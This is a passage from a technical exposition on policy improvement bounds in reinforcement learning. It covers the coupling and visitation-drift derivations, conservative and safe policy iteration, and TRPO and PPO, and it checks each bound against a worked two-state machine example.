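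The penalty has a second factor of $\alpha$ inside $\varepsilon$, which also shrinks as the policies get closer. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so $\bar A(s)$ equals the average difference in advantage between the paired actions. That difference is zero unless the actions differ, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, and its size is at most twice the largest absolute advantage. Hence $\varepsilon\le 2\alpha\max_{s,a}|A^{\text{old}}(s,a)|$, and the penalty is of order $\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

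Schulman and colleagues explain informally that the square arises because the surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so an error requires at least two. The horizon is squared for a similar reason, since an error can occur at any step within the horizon and the disagreement that led to it can occur at any earlier step.

Kakade and Langford remark that a two-state example makes their bound exact for every $\alpha$, but don't give it. In one such example, the old policy earns 0 in both states and never moves. In the first state, the action "leave" earns 1 and moves the agent to the second state for good. In the second, the action "spoil" earns −1. The advantages of these actions are +1 and −1, so a mixture that takes them with probability $\alpha$ gains $\alpha$ per step on average until it first leaves, and loses $\alpha$ per step afterwards. Every inequality in the proof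 is then an equality, up to the simplification of the denominator. Improving the unsimplified bound for mixtures therefore requires more information than $\gamma$, $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and the surrogate gain.

### Why some versions have a 2 and others a 4

Published versions of the bound have different constants because they define $\varepsilon$ differently. Kakade and Langford take the average advantage of the policy being mixed in, whereas Schulman and colleagues take the largest advantage of any single action. Achiam and colleagues use the average advantage of the new policy itself, as in the derivation above.

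| Version | Constant | What $\varepsilon$ is | Policy distance enters as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | 2 | largest average advantage, in any state, of the policy mixed in | $\alpha^2$ |
| Schulman and colleagues | 4 | largest advantage of any single action | $\alpha^2$ |
| Achiam and colleagues | 2 | largest average advantage, in any state, of the new policy | first power |

These agree. For a mixture, the new policy's average advantage is $\alpha$ times that of the policy mixed in, which is why the last row has one fewer power of $\alpha$. The factor of 4 is the product of a 2 from the coupling argument and the 2 in $\varepsilon\le2\alpha\max|A^{\text{old}}|$. *Muesli* (2021) gets the same factor by bounding the drift in the visitation distribution.

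Combining a constant from one row with a definition from another can produce a false theorem. At $\alpha=0.01$, the mixture of the old policy and the fast-and-push policy has a largest average advantage of 0.019, in B. Putting that into a formula with $\alpha^2$ counts one factor of $\alpha$ twice and gives a penalty of 0.00034, but the surrogate's actual error is 0.0018. The opposite mistake, keeping $\varepsilon$ at 1.9 in the last row's formula as the policies get closer, gives a valid but useless bound. The penalty is then $342\alpha$ against a surrogate gain of $\alpha$, so the bound can't guarantee improvement for any step, however small.

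### Replacing the maximum with an average

The $\alpha$ in the coupling argument is the largest distance between the policies in any state, including unvisited states. Checking every state is infeasible for a neural network with a huge state space. Schulman and colleagues proved their theorem with this maximum, but their practical algorithm limits the average KL divergence over visited states. They call this a heuristic and report that it performed about as well as the maximum in their experiments.

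Achiam and colleagues supplied the missing theorem two years later, and credit Peter Chen with deriving an equivalent bound independently. Their proof works directly with the visitation distributions. Let $P^{\pi}$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under $\pi$. A share $1-\gamma$ of discounted time belongs to the starting state, and the rest is one step on from somewhere the policy has already been:

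$$d^{\pi}_{\mu}=(1-\gamma)\mu+\gamma P^{\pi}d^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Writing this for both policies and subtracting gives

$$d^{\text{new}}_{\mu}-d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}=\gamma P^{\text{new}}\big(d^{\text{new}}_{\mu}-d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}\big)+\gamma\big(P^{\text{new}}-P^{\text{old}}\big)d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}.$$

The first term on the right carries forward a difference that already exists. Moving probability between states can't increase its total absolute size, so this term is at most $\gamma$ times the left-hand side. The second term is the new difference that the policies create at states the old policy visits, and its size is at most $2\gamma$ times their average total variation distance there. Rearranging,

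$$\big\|d^{\text{new}}_{\mu}-d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}\big\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big],$$

where $D_{TV}(s)$ is the distance between the two policies' action distributions in $s$, and the left-hand side sums absolute differences without the usual half.

The error in the surrogate is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times this drift. The result is their Corollary 1:

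$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)\ge G-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big],\qquad \varepsilon=\max_s|\bar A(s)|.$$

The constant 2 is correct only with this $\varepsilon$. Adding the penalty instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound.

Corollary 1 is a special case of Theorem 1 in the same paper, which replaces the old policy's value with any function $f$ of the state. The surrogate becomes the average of the one-step error $r+\gamma f(s')-f(s)$ under the new policy's actions minus its average under the old policy's, both at states the old policy visits. With $f=V^{\text{old}}$, this is the surrogate gain above. With $f=V^{\text{new}}$, the penalty vanishes and the bound becomes the exact identity with the policies exchanged. That form is no use for prediction, but it shows that the penalty comes from using a value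 function other than the new policy's.

To bring in KL divergence, Achiam and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality in each state. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}}\big[D_{KL}(s)\big]},$$

and the right-hand side can replace the average distance in Corollary 1. Either direction of the KL divergence works, since total variation is symmetric. In the full switch both directions are infinite, because neither policy ever takes the other's actions, and the KL form gives no bound at all. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this loss by staying with total variation, the distance that the proof itself produces.

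Schulman and colleagues' KL bound looks different because it is based on the squared total variation distance. They use $D_{TV}^2\le D_{KL}$, which is weaker than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of 2, and get a penalty of $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest KL divergence in any state, with their own definition of $\varepsilon$. Factors of 2 are easy to lose here. In a side remark, Metelli and colleagues apply Pinsker's constant for total variation to the full sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so their printed inequality is false.

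For runs of a fixed length $T$, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar bound with average KL divergence, whose penalty grows roughly as $T^2$. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) builds on the 2015 version to train language-model agents.

### The bound on the full switch

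Corollary 1 needs four numbers for the switch to fast and push. The surrogate gain is 1. The policies never agree in A, where the old policy spends all its time, so their average distance is 1. The largest average advantage in absolute value is 1.9, from pushing in B. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 180. Therefore

$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)\ge 1-180\times1.9\times1=-341.$$

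The range of rewards alone rules out any change below −20, so the bound is vacuous by a wide margin. The surrogate is wrong by 18, and the bound allows for an error of 342, which is 19 times as much. The factor of 19 is the product of 10 from the drift and 1.9 from the worst state.

The drift inequality allows the visitation distributions to differ by 18, in a measure that can never exceed 2. They actually differ by 1.8, since 0.9 of the time moves from A to B. The inequality is loose because it counts a new departure at every step of the old policy's path and treats the effect of each as lasting for the whole horizon, although a run that has left A can't leave it again. Capping the drift at 2 raises the bound from −341 to −37. Coupling, without the simplified denominator, limits the drift to $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))$, which is exactly 1.8 at $\alpha=1$, and raises the bound to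 −33.2. On this example, the original 2002 theorem is about ten times tighter than the 2017 one, although it applies only to mixtures, while the later bound applies to any pair of policies.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) makes a comparable improvement to the simulation lemma. Its bound grows more slowly than linearly in the error in the transition probabilities and is tight including its constants. Another option is to leave the drift in the formula, as *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (2020) does. It starts from a bound based on the distance between visitation distributions and calls the usual version, based on the distance between policies, "clearly looser".

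The factor of 1.9 comes from multiplying the drift by the largest $|\bar A(s)|$. This treats every state that loses visits as though its average advantage were +1.9, and every state that gains them as though it were −1.9. That is right for B, but A has an average advantage of only +0.1. Metelli and colleagues instead multiply by the half-span, which is half the gap between the largest and smallest $\bar A(s)$. This is valid because the changes in visitation sum to zero, so adding a constant to $\bar A$ in every state leaves the error unchanged. Here the half-span is $(0.1+1.9)/2=1$, and the bound improves from −341 to −179. With the half-span and the true drift, the penalty is $10\times1.8\times1=18$ and the bound is exactly −17. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) also combines the span with the average distance between policies.

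### When the environment recovers

A weakness of the unsimplified coupling bound is its assumption that two runs, once they diverge, are never in the same state again. This makes no difference for the full switch, because that policy wears out the machine and keeps pushing it. But the mixture with $\alpha=0.1$ repairs a worn machine nine times out of ten, so a run that has left A is usually back a step later. The mixture's true change is −0.08, while the 2002 bound gives −1.7.

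Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, take recovery into account. They were responding to a mismatch between theory and practice. Researchers ran these algorithms with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995, where they performed best, but the 2015 and 2017 bounds go to minus infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even for per-step performance. The true per-step difference instead converges to the difference in long-run average reward.

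Their bound replaces one of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how long a difference in the current state affects later states under the new policy. With two states, the coefficient is $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the probability of staying in A minus the probability of moving from B to A. The mixture has the same chance of being in A next from either state, so $\lambda=0$ and the coefficient is 1 instead of 10. A policy that plays slow in A and push in B never leaves the state it starts in, so $\lambda=1$ and the coefficient is the full effective horizon.

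| | Full switch | Mixture, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gain | +1 | +0.1 |
| True change | −17 | −0.08 |
| Schulman and colleagues | −683 | −6.74 |
| Achiam and colleagues | −341 | −3.32 |
| Metelli and colleagues | −179 | −1.70 |
| Kakade and Langford | −33.2 | −1.70 |
| Dai and Gluzman | −33.2 | −0.24 |

The drawback of this improvement is that the coefficient depends on how the environment behaves under the new policy, which data from the old policy may not show. For example, data collected only while a machine was in working order doesn't show whether a worn machine can recover.

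### The number that isn't in the data

From the old policy's data, we can estimate the average distance between the policies and, if the old policy tries the relevant actions often enough, the surrogate gain. We can't estimate $\varepsilon$ this way, because it is a maximum over all states. In the example, the 1.9 comes from B, which the old policy never visits.

Suppose pushing a worn machine gave a reward of −10 instead of −1. The old policy never pushes, so its records would be identical and the surrogate gain would still be +1, but the full switch would change the value by −98. No calculation from those records alone can distinguish the two machines, so any valid bound must use outside knowledge about the worst state.

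The outside knowledge is usually the range of the rewards. Kakade and Langford substitute the largest possible reward for $\varepsilon$ in their normalised units. Metelli and colleagues show that, in unnormalised values, this substitution makes the penalty grow with the cube of the effective horizon instead of its square. In the original example, the range of rewards puts every value between −10 and 20, so no advantage exceeds 30 in size. With $\varepsilon=30$, Corollary 1 guarantees that the full switch lowers the value by at most 5,399.

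## Guaranteed improvement at every update

Policy iteration, which switches to the highest-valued action in every state, never lowers performance if the action values are exact, because that action never has a negative advantage. On the two-state machine, the first update produces the best policy, which chooses fast in A and repair in B. At the second update, no action has a positive advantage, so the algorithm stops.

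With estimated action values, one bad estimate can break this guarantee. Suppose the agent estimates the value of pushing a worn machine as 9.1 instead of 7.1, and its other estimates are exact. Repair is worth 9, so the greedy update now chooses fast in A and push in B, and the value falls by 17. The old policy never visits B, so the average error over its data is zero despite the bad estimate. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* describes the same mechanism in large problems. Value estimates are often poor in states the old policy rarely visits, the errors lead to harmful choices there, and changes elsewhere in the policy can then make those states common. Schulman and colleagues say that when advantages are estimated, it is typically unavoidable that some states have a negative average advantage.

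### Conservative policy iteration

In conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford treat the greedy policy as a candidate, $\pi'$, and mix it into the old policy with weight $\alpha$:

$$\pi^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi^{\text{old}}(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

The candidate may be worse than the old policy in some states, so long as its policy advantage, $\mathbb{A}$, is positive. Let $M$ be the size of its largest average advantage in any state. The coupling argument then gives their improvement theorem:

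$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\Big).$$

A small enough step therefore always improves the policy. In normalised values, with the largest possible reward $R$ in place of the unknown $M$ and a simpler denominator, the guarantee is a quadratic in $\alpha$ with its maximum at

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R},\qquad\text{where the guaranteed gain is}\quad\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

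At this $\alpha$ the penalty is exactly half the predicted gain.

The steps are tiny. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy advantage of 0.1 in normalised units, a tenth of the largest possible, the prescribed $\alpha$ is 0.00025. The new policy therefore follows the candidate on average once in 4,000 steps, or about once in 40 runs of average length. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some caution is necessary, because the surrogate predicts an impossible gain of 10 on the same scale for a full switch.

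The full algorithm also has to cope with sampling error. It assumes a "greedy policy chooser", a routine that returns a candidate whose policy advantage is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, not a largest advantage.) Each round has four steps:

1. Call the chooser to get a candidate.
2. Estimate the candidate's policy advantage to within $\varepsilon/3$, using runs that start from the restart distribution.
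3. If the estimate is below $2\varepsilon/3$, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, subtract $\varepsilon/3$ from the estimate, compute $\alpha$ from the result, mix in the candidate and go back to the first step.

The stopping rule also limits the running time. An estimate of at least $2\varepsilon/3$ means that the true policy advantage is at least $\varepsilon/3$, so each update gains at least $(\varepsilon/3)^2/(8R)=\varepsilon^2/(72R)$. Normalised values lie between 0 and $R$, so there can be at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ updates. With $R=1$, the limit is 7,200 calls to the chooser at a tolerance of 0.1 and 720,000 at 0.01. It does not depend on the number of states. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampling, every update improves the policy, the algorithm stops within the limit, and no candidate has a policy advantage of $2\varepsilon$ or more over the policy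 it returns.

### How much of the true gain the theorem certifies

Suppose the candidate policy on the two-state machine is the bad one, which chooses fast in A and push in B. The true change in value is $\alpha-18\alpha^2$, which is positive for $\alpha$ between 0 and about 0.056 and largest at about 0.028. With $\mathbb{A}=0.1$ and $M=1.9$, the improvement theorem guarantees improvement only for $\alpha$ below about 0.003.

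| | Certifies improvement for α below | Best α | Gain at that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Safe policy iteration | 0.0056 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| Conservative policy iteration, $M$ known | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0.00074 |
| Conservative policy iteration, reward range only | 0.00017 | 0.000083 | 0.000042 |

The last row uses Kakade and Langford's formula for $\alpha$, after adding 1 to every reward so that rewards run from 0 to 3. Its step is more than 300 times smaller than the best one. The theorem is just as conservative for good candidates. For the best policy, fast and repair, any $\alpha$ up to 1 improves on the old policy, but the theorem guarantees improvement only for values below 0.11 because it assumes that the states the new policy adds are bad.

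Safe policy iteration, which Pirotta, Restelli and others published in 2013 and Metelli and colleagues extended in 2021, gets larger steps from a tighter bound. It sets

$$\alpha=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\,\Delta\,\mathrm{sp}}\Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the summed absolute difference between candidate and old policy, averaged over the states the old policy visits, and $\mathrm{sp}$ is the gap between the candidate's largest and smallest average advantages. As the old policy approaches the best one, these quantities shrink and the algorithm can take full steps. Kakade and Langford's $\alpha$ never exceeds $(1-\gamma)/4$. Metelli and colleagues prove that their version reaches the optimum in finitely many updates if the optimal policy is unique and every policy visits every state.

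They also propose a version with a separate $\alpha$ for each state, which leaves the old policy unchanged in states where the candidate's average advantage is negative or that the old policy never visits. This is clearly the right rule for the machine, since it mixes in *fast* in A and keeps *repair* in B. But choosing many coefficients at once requires a looser bound, which reduces $\alpha$ in A to 0.00028, a tenth of what the single-coefficient version allows. Such small steps only make sense when estimates are unreliable. With exact action values, as Metelli and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary policy iteration can safely take full steps and converges much faster.

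### Trust region policy optimization

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because each update adds another network to the mixture. Schulman and colleagues built trust region policy optimization (TRPO) on their bound for any pair of policies. Their argument for monotone improvement is short. Define

$$F(\pi)=V^{\text{old}}(\mu)+G(\pi)-C\max_s D_{KL}(s),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,a}|A^{\text{old}}(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

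where $G(\pi)$ is the surrogate gain and $D_{KL}(s)$ the divergence between the two policies in state $s$. The bound makes $F(\pi)$ a lower limit on the value of every policy. At the old policy, the gain and the divergence are both zero, so $F$ equals the true value there. If the new policy maximises $F$, then

$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)\ge F(\pi^{\text{new}})\ge F(\pi^{\text{old}})=V^{\text{old}}(\mu).$$

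Optimisation theorists call this method minorize-maximize because it constructs a function that lies below the objective and touches it at the current point, maximises that function, and repeats. The argument holds even when the maximisation is imperfect, as long as the new policy's $F$ is no lower than the current policy's.

TRPO maximises the surrogate gain inside a trust region instead of maximising $F$. The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most a fixed limit. Schulman and colleagues dropped the penalty because the theoretical $C$ would make the steps very small, and they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. In practice, the algorithm approximates the gain linearly and the divergence quadratically, computes the best step under those approximations, and shortens it until the measured divergence is within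 the limit and the estimated gain is positive.

Schulman and colleagues used a divergence limit of 0.01 in all their locomotion experiments. At $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem can't certify a policy that uses this whole allowance, however good the policy is. $C$ is then 39,600 times the largest advantage. If the divergence is at most $D$ in every state, Pinsker's inequality limits the surrogate gain to about $141\sqrt{D}$ times the largest advantage. The penalty therefore exceeds any possible gain once $D$ is above 0.000013, and 0.01 is nearly 800 times that threshold.

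Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out another way in which TRPO departs from the theorem. TRPO maximises a linear function inside a trust region, which always leads to the edge of the region, so it attempts the largest step allowed. The theorem's best step, which balances gain against penalty, is far smaller.

TRPO nevertheless worked well in simulation. It learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits, while a version with a fixed penalty failed to learn forward hopping or walking. Schulman and colleagues say that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", but their evidence is learning curves averaged over five runs, which can rise smoothly even if performance sometimes drops in individual runs. They could test a constraint on the maximum divergence, which the theorem requires, only on a small pole-balancing task,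 where it led to somewhat slower learning than a constraint on the average divergence.

### Proximal policy optimization

TRPO's steps are expensive to compute. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and others published in 2017, replaces the trust region with a change to the objective. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

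$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $\hat A$ is the action's estimated advantage and $c$ is usually 0.1 or 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once $\rho$ passes $1+c$. If it is negative, the objective stops rising once $\rho$ falls below $1-c$. Ordinary gradient steps then have no incentive to push the ratio further.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy outside a region, but it doesn't keep the policy inside. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) notes that all the ratios start at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, which can be arbitrarily large. After a ratio has gone too far, its gradient is zero and nothing in the objective pulls it back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the same criticism and concludes that PPO needs extra tuning,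 such as early stopping, to prevent collapses.

Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could still be 0.1, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee improvement. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* calculates that the guarantee at $\gamma=0.99$ requires a distance below 0.0025 in the worst state. This limit equals Kakade and Langford's $\alpha$ for the largest possible policy advantage. Clipping also leaves the state distribution uncorrected. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) points out that the ratio for one action doesn't correct the probability of the whole path that led to it.

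| | The 2015 theorem | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the step | penalty from $\gamma$ and the largest advantage | fixed KL limit, such as 0.01 | clipped ratios, often with early stopping |
| Where it compares policies | every state | average over sampled states | sampled actions |
| Advantages | exact | estimates from runs | estimates from a value network |
| Optimisation | maximum of the lower bound | one approximate step, then shortening | several passes of gradient steps |
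| Test before accepting | lower bound no worse than the old value | estimated gain positive, KL within limit | none in the basic algorithm |

The reward can change too. The standard PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues examined rescales rewards by a running estimate of their spread and cuts off extreme values. This may make a large penalty for a rare accident much smaller than the designer intended, and a guarantee about the processed reward wouldn't extend to the original one.

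### Whether practice follows the theory

Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on a simulated humanoid with TRPO, PPO and a stripped-down PPO without the additions found mainly in code. They measured the change between successive policies every 25 updates. All three algorithms kept the average KL divergence within TRPO's limit, which was 0.07 for this task, but none kept the probability ratios within the range that PPO's clipping is meant to enforce. The divergence trended upwards in the stripped-down PPO, while in the full version it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Both versions used the same clipping rule, so the code-level additions must have changed how far the policy moved.

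Those additions also affected performance. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four of them (value clipping, reward scaling, network initialisation and a falling learning rate) on two tasks, with five random seeds and a search over learning rates. They conclude that such details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* takes an average KL divergence of about 0.05 from this study and calls it at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. That factor seems to come from dividing the KL divergence by 0.0025, which is a limit on total variation distance. The gap is larger when both figures are total variation distances. Two Gaussian action distributions with equal variance and a KL divergence of 0.05 have a total variation distance of about 0.13, which is about 50 times the limit.

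Wang and colleagues asked whether respecting a trust region helps. Standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch of data, consistently broke the ratio limit on a simulated hopping robot. PPO with one pass and the plain policy gradient, which has no trust region, both stayed within the limit but learned worse policies than standard PPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the value network, which gets far more training when the algorithm makes more passes. When they gave the plain policy gradient extra value-network updates and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on standard control tasks.

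This suggests that researchers credited trust regions for successes that came largely from better advantage estimates. It doesn't refute the improvement theorem, because none of these algorithms met the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes exact advantages, so it is compatible with this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also argue that in chaotic systems, such as robots making contact with the ground, a tiny change in a policy's parameters can change its value abruptly, so the gradient may not exist. The bounds still hold because they depend on changes in action probabilities. But if a deterministic policy shifts its chosen torque by a millionth, its total variation distance from the old policy is 1, and the bounds guarantee almost nothing.

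Recent convergence proofs for PPO mostly avoid its standard clipping rule, which is hard to analyse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves convergence for a version with KL regularisation, which keeps the probability ratios within fixed limits. If the clipping thresholds are wide enough, clipping never takes effect, so the proof shows no benefit from it. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) analyses active clipping, but with a simpler rule that discards extreme ratios in both directions regardless of the advantage's sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, warns that PPO does not make the update "mathematically safe".

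A more direct test of monotone improvement would update the same starting policy many times, using different data each time, and count how many of the resulting policies are worse. *Moments Matter* (2026) defines the quantity needed for this test, the post-update return distribution. The researchers apply the same update rule to a fixed policy with different small batches of data, then run each resulting policy in the environment. The spread of returns shows how much the outcome of an update depends on which data the agent happened to draw, which an averaged learning curve hides.

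Some bad updates are hard to reverse. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies agents that learn to bid in auctions. The best bids can lie just above the level needed to win, and one noisy update can push most of the policy's bids below it. An agent that loses every auction in a run spends nothing and earns nothing. If this happens in every run of a batch, the basic policy-gradient estimate is zero and gives no direction for improving the policy. The agent may recover, but only after it happens to sample a winning bid.

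### Raising a floor under the value

One recent response is to change how the algorithm estimates values. The older guarantees require accurate values for essentially every state and action, which a neural network or any other compact approximation can't provide. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* replaces accurate estimates with deliberate underestimates. Its algorithm, Reliable Policy Iteration, chooses a function $f$ that satisfies two conditions for every state and action:

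$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big]\ \ge\ f(s,a)\ \ge\ f_{\text{previous}}(s,a),$$

where $a'$ comes from the current policy. Applying the left-hand inequality repeatedly shows that $f$ never exceeds the policy's true action value. The right-hand inequality prevents the estimate from falling. Among the functions that satisfy both, the algorithm takes the one farthest from the previous estimate, and then makes the usual greedy update. A conservative variant mixes in the greedy policy instead, with an $\alpha$ that maximises a lower bound on performance relative to $f$.

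The lower bound on the value never decreases, but the true value can. If the bound is 6 in a state where the current policy is worth 10, an update may lower the true value to 6 without breaking the guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than Kakade and Langford's, but it holds for any class of functions if the algorithm can enforce the conditions everywhere and starts from a valid lower bound. The algorithm can also get stuck, since the class may contain no function that raises the bound. The paper presents this as the tradeoff for refusing harmful updates.

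The experiments compared Reliable Policy Iteration with ordinary conservative policy iteration and other baselines on two small problems with known dynamics. In an inventory task with 50 stock levels, conservative and safe policy iteration estimated values accurately, but their policies were no better for it. Reliable Policy Iteration had the best average final performance on this task and on a 50-state chain with rewards in only two states, where conservative policy iteration learned very slowly. The experiments on simulated robots added the conditions as a penalty to a standard deep-learning algorithm. Average scores over five runs rose from 200 to 320 on a walking task and from 565 to 632 on a running task. The guarantee doesn't apply to these runs, because a penalty can't enforce the conditions exactly and the estimates sometimes exceeded the measured returns early in training.

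### Collecting data where the new policy will go

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr) argues against small updates. Improvement depends on how accurate the value estimates are in the states the next policy will visit. Small updates keep those states close to the old data, but an algorithm could instead move the data toward those states.

The proposed algorithm freezes the policy it is evaluating, called the target, and collects data with a separate behaviour policy. The behaviour policy keeps moving towards actions that look better than the target's, and its data improve the estimates of the target's values in the states the behaviour policy reaches. When those estimates stop changing much, the behaviour policy becomes the new target. The new target can differ greatly from the old one because the behaviour policy's changes have accumulated over many rounds.

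The theorem behind this requires the last change in the behaviour policy to be small. At $\gamma=0.99$, with a policy advantage a tenth of the largest possible and no estimation error, that change must be below 0.0005 in every state. Kakade and Langford's simplified bound certifies improvement below the same limit for the same policy advantage. However, a conservative update gains only a tiny fraction of the candidate's advantage, while here the target policy gets all of it at once.

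Sandhu and Parr built the method into PPO. On 16 Atari games with five runs each, a version that updated the target every ninth round made changes about six times as large as PPO's, measured by KL divergence. It scored significantly better than PPO on seven games (at a lenient threshold of $p=0.1$), and its median score was 104% of PPO's. On 12 simulated control tasks, a version with an eighth of the updates had a median score of 97% of PPO's, but only 73% on a walking task. Large updates are evidently less dangerous than the worst-case theory implies, but they didn't always improve scores.

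A second version updated the target only when the estimates had settled, except that on Atari it forced an update after 33 rounds without one. It updated the target in 3% of rounds in *Double Dunk* and 4% in *Breakout*, close to the rate that forced updates alone would produce. The estimates had therefore hardly ever settled, and the theorem did not cover most of the updates. Its scores in the two games were still 99% and 111% of PPO's.

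On a physical machine, the behaviour policy learns that pushing a worn machine is harmful by wearing the machine out and pushing it. This damages the machine even though the target stays unchanged. A simulator removes this problem to the extent that it is accurate.

### Improvement on average

A certified improvement raises the average value over starting states, but it can lower the value from some of them. On the two-state machine, the 2002 theorem certifies the mixture with $\alpha=0.0015$. The value from A rises by 0.00146, but the value from B falls by 0.00154 because the new policy sometimes pushes. The theorem still holds because every run starts in A, but an operator who receives a worn machine is slightly worse off.

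The choice of restart distribution can make this much worse. Kakade and Langford's algorithm improves the average over restarts, but they conclude that, in general, not every update can also improve performance from the real starting distribution. Suppose half the training runs start in A and half in B, and the old policy plays slow in A and push in B. Its values are 10 and −10, for an average of 0. A new policy that plays fast in A and repairs half the time in B has values of 4.48 and 2.76, for an average of 3.62. The average over restarts has risen, but in use every run starts in A, where performance has fallen by more than half.

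Individual runs can also get worse even when the average from the real starting state improves. The cautious policy scores 10 on every run, but under the certified mixture, a run that begins with fast, pushes once and then makes only cautious choices scores 8.39.

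## How estimation errors accumulate in approximate policy iteration

Conservative updates protect the policy from getting worse but are very slow. Approximate policy iteration instead makes the full greedy update every time, using estimated values, without this protection. The performance-difference lemma bounds how much performance a single update can lose, and a short argument extends the bound to the long run.

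### One greedy update

Let $f$ be an estimate of the old policy's value that is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest score $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$. Errors in $f$ change each score by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the chosen action's score may be too high by as much as $\gamma\varepsilon$ and the score of the old policy's action too low by the same amount. The new policy's average advantage over the old one is therefore at least $-2\gamma\varepsilon$ in every state.

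Because this limit holds wherever the new policy goes, the lemma gives

$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)\ \ge\ -\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the classical bound that Kakade and Langford quote. At $\gamma=0.99$ it allows a loss of $198\varepsilon$.

The two-state machine comes very close to this bound. The cautious policy is worth 10 in A and 9 in B. Suppose the estimate is 1.06 too low in A and 1.06 too high in B, so that a worn machine looks better than a working one. Pushing then scores 8.054 and repairing 8.046, and the greedy policy chooses fast in A and push in B. The value in B falls from 9 to −10, a loss of 19, while the bound is $18\times1.06=19.08$.

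### Many greedy updates

The next update starts from the worse policy, so losses can build up. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates and $\Delta_k$ its largest shortfall, in any state, from the value of the best policy. To bound $\Delta_{k+1}$, imagine an agent that follows $\pi_{k+1}$ for one step and then returns to $\pi_k$. With exact values, it would fall short by at most $\gamma\Delta_k$, since the best policy's action is among its options and the shortfall of $\pi_k$ starts only a step later. Estimation errors in choosing the first action cost at most another $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Finally, let the agent continue with $\pi_{k+1}$ instead of returning to $\pi_k$. This costs at most the loss from one greedy update, again delayed by a step. Altogether,

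$$\Delta_{k+1}\ \le\ \gamma\Delta_k+2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\,\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ =\ \gamma\Delta_k+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each update shrinks the inherited shortfall by a factor of $\gamma$ and adds up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the long run the two effects balance:

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\Delta_k\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

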